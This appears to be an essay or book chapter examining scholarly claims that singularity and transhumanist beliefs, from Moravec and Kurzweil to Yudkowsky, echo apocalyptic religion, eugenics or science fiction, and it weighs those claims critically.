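### Moravec and Apocalyptic AI

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described uploading in the magazine *Analog* in 1978 and at greater length in *Mind Children* (1988). In the book's best-known passage, a robot surgeon operates on an awake patient, scanning a thin layer of the brain and writing a program that imitates it. The patient can press a button to switch between the layer and the program. When the two feel the same, the surgeon removes the layer and starts on the next. At the end the skull is empty, the old body dies, and the program moves into a new one. In the 2012 discussion, Stross recommended the book as the best treatment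 of the subject.

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, thinks that Moravec's and Kurzweil's books repeat a very old pattern, which he calls Apocalyptic AI. Ancient Jewish and Christian texts such as 4 Ezra and the Book of Revelation promised that God would soon defeat evil, set up a purified kingdom and give the faithful new bodies like those of angels. In a passage quoted by Cole-Turner (2012), in *The Singularity and the Rapture*, Geraci lists four elements that the new faith borrows from the old one:

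- **A dualistic world.** The ancient texts set good against evil. In Moravec and Kurzweil, a valuable mind struggles with a body that holds it back.
- **Alienation.** The faithful suffered under wicked rulers. Moravec's humans learn slowly, forget quickly and die, and he calls the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" the worst aspect of death.
- **A transcendent new world.** Cyberspace takes the place of God's kingdom. Moravec expects robots to spread through the universe and leave behind "a subtler world, with less action and even more thought".
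- **Purified bodies.** Uploaded people first live in robots and later need only simulated bodies. Kurzweil writes that in a virtual environment "a virtual body will do just fine".

Geraci adds that both men treat the change as inevitable and expect to bring back the dead by simulating them. These similarities are real, and Kurzweil's hopes for his father make the last one hard to deny. The dualism is less convincing, because God punishes Babylon in Revelation for its wickedness, while forgetting telephone numbers is not a moral failing and nobody judges the brain for it. Geraci also treats the engineer Kevin Warwick, who expects people to add computers to their brains without giving up their bodies, as an exception, but Warwick's view is close to the gradual merger Kurzweil prefers in his 2005 book.

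The four elements fit other writers unevenly. Yudkowsky needs two rows because he changed his mind.

| | Dualistic world | Alienation | Transcendent new world | Purified bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge | Weak: the human era ends, but neither era is evil | Some: he wanted to be cleverer and live for ever | Yes, but people can't understand it and may not survive to see it | Possible, but he doubts that the same person would last |
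| Tipler | Weak: minds are programs that any computer could run | Some: death and endless repetition horrify him | Yes, in simulations near the end of time | Yes: the dead could wake in the bodies they had at twenty |
| Yudkowsky, 1996–2000 | Strong: he would side with "Them" against "Us" | Strong: he wanted to leave human limits behind as fast as possible | Yes | Implied by the godhood he wanted open to all |
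| Yudkowsky, 2025 | No | No | No: everyone dies unless governments stop it | No |
| Kurzweil | Partial: he values the pattern above the material | Strong: death is a tragedy | Yes: the universe wakes up | Yes: tiny robots, then virtual bodies |

Apocalypticism requires a perfected world to follow the corrupt one. Vinge fits this definition badly because he promises no salvation, and Yudkowsky's later view fits even worse. He no longer predicts a perfected world, so he doesn't count as apocalyptic in this sense, although critics call him a doomsday prophet. His warning is closer to those that physicists gave about nuclear war.

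Geraci based his thesis on popular science books, and it fits Moravec and Kurzweil much better than it fits everyone who expects a singularity. His evidence that the books spread is mixed. In a survey he promoted on robots.net and other sites, 30 per cent of the robotics enthusiasts who responded had read at least one of them. He doesn't report how many people answered, and enthusiasts who knew the books may have been more likely to respond. When he visited Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked, many people told him they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims before. The ideas did reach the United States Congress, where a 2007 Joint Economic Committee report on nanotechnology cited Kurzweil and discussed the singularity.

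### Robots in Japan

If Christianity shaped what Americans expect from robots, people in a country with other religions should expect something else, and Geraci thinks the Japanese do. Followers of Shinto, Japan's indigenous religion, find *kami*, or sacred power, in trees, rocks and things people make. In the early days of industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals when factories installed them, and the workers brought flowers. Makoto Nishimura built a golden automaton in 1928 to celebrate Emperor Hirohito's accession, and it looked so much like a Buddhist sculpture that some people prayed to it.

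The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the potential for buddhahood, though in the form of Buddhism he had in mind, everything has that potential. He also said that nobody can be sure a robot will ever be conscious. In all these examples, robots join the existing world as friends or fellow creatures, and nobody expects them to end it.

Two cultures are too few to show what caused the difference. Japan also had its own comics, labour shortages and industrial history, any of which might make people welcome robots. Geraci admits that the subject needs much more data, and that scholars have no idea how India's religions might affect robotics there. Vinge is also an awkward case, because he had no Shinto upbringing but turned to animism when he wanted a religious parallel to Digital Gaia.

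### Kurzweil and Hal Lindsey

Ronald Cole-Turner, a theologian at Pittsburgh Theological Seminary, compared Kurzweil with a modern bestseller instead of an ancient text. In *The Late Great Planet Earth* (1970), Hal Lindsey and Carole Carlson read the Bible as a timetable. Jesus said that "this generation" would not pass away before the end came, and Lindsey took him to mean the generation that saw the founding of Israel in 1948. He concluded that the end could come within forty years or so. The Rapture would remove the believers, and seven years of tribulation would follow. Christ would then return and rule for a thousand years. After one last rebellion, he would pull apart the atoms of the galaxy and reassemble them into a new heaven and earth.

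Cole-Turner finds that Lindsey and Kurzweil agree that the great changes will come within a generation, in distinct stages that people can know in advance. He also finds a counterpart to the Rapture in Kurzweil's discussion of a suggestion by the futurist John Smart that advanced civilisations fill their region of space with intelligence, create a new universe and leave this one.

Lindsey and Kurzweil differ mainly over technology. Lindsey thinks it mostly makes human wickedness more destructive and that only God can rescue people, whereas Kurzweil expects technology to rescue them. Kurzweil's God also arrives at the end, as much a result of the process as its cause, rather than being there from the beginning like Lindsey's. Cole-Turner warns against exaggerating their difference over the human role, since people also stop directing events in Kurzweil's story once machines overtake them.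 Kurzweil's cheerfulness is closer to that of Rob Bell, the evangelical author of *Love Wins*, who doubts that a loving God would create billions of people to send them to hell. Cole-Turner finds a better match for Lindsey's frightening side in Vinge, whose superhuman minds may not be kind.

The three points of agreement aren't enough to make something a religion. Climate scientists also expect great changes within a generation, describe them in stages and think people can know them in advance. Lindsey and Kurzweil are more tellingly alike in how they ask for trust, though Cole-Turner does not make this comparison. Lindsey argues that predictions should be judged by their record, and that because the Bible's prophecies about Jesus came true, readers should believe the rest. Kurzweil also supports his dates with his record, and each man judged for himself whether the earlier predictions had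 come true.

Lindsey's forty years ended in 1988. Cole-Turner observes that when a dated prophecy fails, the wider faith often survives and believers revise the details. The first Christians did this when decades passed and the general resurrection didn't come. Kurzweil has so far kept 2045 but changed what he predicts will happen then. Unlike Lindsey's readers, Kurzweil's can check his argument before the date arrives, by measuring how fast computers get cheaper. Those measurements already suggest that 2045 is too early.

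### Where the ideas came from

Stross goes furthest in tracing these beliefs to Christianity. In *Dude you broke the future* (2018), he calls transhumanism "a warmed-over Christian heresy" whose followers are mostly vehement atheists but can't escape the history of their own civilisation. He treats the singularity as a story, counts the miracles its plot needs, and concludes that its believers have reinvented Christianity.

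A similar plot is weak evidence that one story descends from another, because people who fear death might invent the same story independently. A better candidate for an ancestor is Nikolai Fyodorov, a nineteenth-century Russian Orthodox thinker who taught that humanity's common task was to resurrect all its forebears by scientific means. He worked as a librarian in Moscow, where the young Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, later a pioneer of rocketry, came to study. Prisco's hope of raising all the dead is very close to Fyodorov's. But neither Good's 1965 paper nor Vinge's 1993 paper mentions Fyodorov, and both men could have developed their ideas by thinking about computers.

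Julian Huxley is a clearer link between transhumanism and religion. He popularized the word "transhumanism", and he wrote both *Religion Without Revelation* and the introduction to the English edition of Teilhard's *The Phenomenon of Man*. He said he wanted evolution to supply a new religion.

In *The Singularity: A Crucial Phase in Divine Self-Actualization?* (2008), the philosopher Michael Zimmerman traces the idea that human beings can become divine, from Saint Paul through Luther and Hegel to Kurzweil. Hegel thought that God becomes fully actual only as humanity achieves complete self-consciousness. Kurzweil gives this role to humanity's posthuman descendants, who will make the whole universe conscious.

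Zimmerman says that posthumanists draw on this tradition "wittingly or unwittingly", which makes his claim hard to test, since it includes writers who have never read Hegel. Some of his evidence is weak. He finds something sacred in the capital S of "Singularity", but people also capitalise the Industrial Revolution. He quotes a scientist who called a stem-cell discovery "the Holy Grail", but scientists use that phrase for almost any long-sought goal. Unlike Stross, he doesn't mean the comparison with religion as an insult. He thinks that if the universe did begin to wake up, theologians would have to reconsider what they mean by God.

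Hava Tirosh-Samuelson, a historian of Jewish thought, argued in 2012 that transhumanism is a "secularist faith". She said it takes hopes such as immortality out of their religious setting and credits technology with the power to save people. This fits what Kurzweil says, without assuming that he has a hidden theology. But "faith" also suggests belief without enough evidence, and the strength of the evidence varies between his claims. For example, he had good evidence that computers would get cheaper but hardly any that light could go faster.

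The German scholar Oliver Krüger gives a more complicated history, which includes eighteenth-century materialism, cybernetics and theories of progress as well as Teilhard. At a transhumanist congress in London in 2000, nobody he talked to had heard of Kurzweil, and in *Virtualität und Unsterblichkeit* Krüger (2019) admits he wondered whether Kurzweil belonged in his study at all. Around 2009 he thought the whole movement might be a short-lived fashion of the millennium, because several of its organisations had closed. He credits Kurzweil's 2005 book and Singularity University with reviving the debate.

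Krüger also finds that religious and secular ideas of progress mix more now than they used to. The transhumanist groups that pray, preach and promise resurrection mostly came after the more secular Extropians, who favored free markets. This suggests that transhumanism is not simply Christianity with God removed, since the religious element should then have been strongest at the start and faded.

In 2024, Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who once co-led Google's work on AI ethics, and the philosopher Émile Torres proposed a different origin for belief in the singularity, twentieth-century eugenics. They group singularitarianism with six other movements under the acronym TESCREAL, which stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism here means the hope of spreading minds through space, and Rationalism refers to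 the community that formed around Yudkowsky's essays on clear thinking. Effective altruists try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, and longtermists give great moral weight to the far future. Gebru and Torres argue that the seven movements share members and values, that they inherited their aims from eugenics, and that their promise of utopia drives the race to build artificial general intelligence.

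It is easy to show that the movements under this label share members, and Huxley was president of Britain's Eugenics Society. But the label also covers people who want opposite things. Yudkowsky wants governments to stop anyone from building a superintelligence, while Kurzweil looks forward to it. Many effective altruists spend their money on mosquito nets. Belonging to one of these movements therefore can't explain why somebody joins the race to build superintelligence.

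In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the science journalist Adam Becker, who trained as an astrophysicist, attacks much the same group. He describes an ideology of technological salvation that reduces every problem to a technical one, makes its backers richer and promises to overcome all limits, including death. He also argues at length that the plans would not work, an objection that does not depend on whether their supporters' beliefs are religious. Mars, for example, has almost no air, poisonous soil and dangerous radiation.

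*We need to escape the Gernsback Continuum*, a commentary on Becker's book, emphasizes another source, the science fiction that shaped Silicon Valley's dreams. Its author had earlier compared debates about artificial general intelligence with Renaissance alchemy. Christianity, eugenics, science fiction and alchemy may all have influenced belief in the singularity, but the number of candidates shows how easily a resemblance can be taken for an influence.

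### What the believers say

Kurzweil answers that he came to his views by trying to time his inventions. That explains where his beliefs came from but doesn't address their resemblance to religion, which he more or less concedes when he tells Bill Gates that people need a new religion.

Yudkowsky gave a better answer in a 2008 essay, *Is Humanism a Religion-Substitute?* He imagines that a scan of his brain while he watches a space shuttle launch shows the same activity as in a believer at worship. He argues that the launch would still not be a substitute for religion if people would have felt the same awe in a world that had never invented religion. People who dreamed of flying with magic potions before the Wright brothers were wrong about the potions, but not wrong to want to fly.

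His test works well on the singularity, though it doesn't show that every part of the belief is independent of religion. In a world without religion, people would surely still want not to die. It is much less certain that they would expect one event, in a year they could name, to end death, poverty and ignorance together.

The sociologist James Hughes, who used to run the World Transhumanist Association, accepts much of the comparison. In a 2012 article on what he calls the techno-millennial imagination, he treats the wish to transform human life as ancient and common to many cultures. Before the Enlightenment people expressed it through religion and magic, and afterwards some turned to science. On this view, belief in the singularity resembles religion because both come from that wish. History supports him at least on immortality, since China's first emperor sent expeditions to find an elixir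 of life in the third century BC.

In *Will the “Geek Rapture” Nonsense Ever Stop?*, the pseudonymous blogger Singularity Utopia (2011) goes further and calls the singularity the opposite of religion, because it rests on confidence in human powers instead of supernatural ones. Some enthusiasts have made this claim harder to defend. One Facebook group asked its members to send messages about the singularity to friends or strangers on the first day of every month, at 20:45 or earlier, in honour of the year 2045. It told them that greater awareness would make the singularity come sooner.

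Surveys can't settle the matter either. The World Transhumanist Association surveyed its members several times in the 2000s. Most of those who replied were atheist, agnostic or otherwise secular, but a sizeable minority called themselves religious or spiritual. The members chose whether to answer, so the results may not describe transhumanists in general. The secular majority is also consistent with Geraci's view, since he thinks the popular authors reject the Jewish and Christian God but keep the story those religions tell.

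Much of the disagreement is about what "religion" means. Geraci uses the historian David Chidester's definition of religion as the negotiation of what it means to be human in relation to the superhuman and the subhuman. Transhumanism easily meets this definition, but so would a good deal of science fiction and perhaps the campaign for animal rights. The MIT Press Reader cites the religion scholar Robert Orsi, who emphasises people's relationships with gods, angels and spirits. By that standard, Levandowski's church was at least an attempt at a religion, while someone who has only read Kurzweil and changed their pension plan as a result does not have one.

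### Whether the forecast is false

Geraci writes that these theologies affect public life "regardless of whether" their predictions are accurate, and he does not argue that the singularity won't happen. He is right to keep the questions apart, because an idea can resemble a religious one and still be true. In 1931 the Belgian priest Georges Lemaître proposed that the universe had begun as a single "primeval atom". The astronomer Fred Hoyle disliked such theories partly because they reminded him of Genesis. They do resemble Genesis, but in 1965 astronomers reported evidence for them in the form of radiation left over from the hot early universe.

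An idea can be true even if its origins are objectionable. Karl Pearson, who developed the standard measure of correlation, was a committed eugenicist, and scientists of every political opinion use his formula because it works. Gebru and Torres may be right that people should examine the values in ideas they inherit, but whether a machine can design a better machine is still an engineering question.

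The origins of a belief matter when somebody asks others to take his word for it. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of superhuman machines by 2045 and then hears a forecaster predict them. If the forecaster is twice as likely to make this prediction when it is true as when it is false, the odds go from 3:7 to 6:7, or about 46 per cent. If the forecaster longs to live for ever and would have made the prediction anyway, the reader should stay at 30 per cent. Discovering a religious motive can therefore cancel the effect of a prediction, but it can't reduce the probability below the reader's original estimate.

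Kevin Kelly suggested a way to detect such motives. A participant in the discussion by Doctorow and colleagues quotes him as saying that people who predict a utopian future always expect it before they die. Kurzweil's prediction fits this pattern if he lives to 97. Vinge would have been 86 at the end of the period he predicted. But in 2012, when Stuart Armstrong and his colleague Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions about the arrival of human-level AI, they found no tendency for the dates to fall just within the forecasters' own lifetimes. More than a third of the predictions were for roughly 15 to 25 years ahead, which is soon enough to be exciting, though by then most people will have forgotten who made the prediction.
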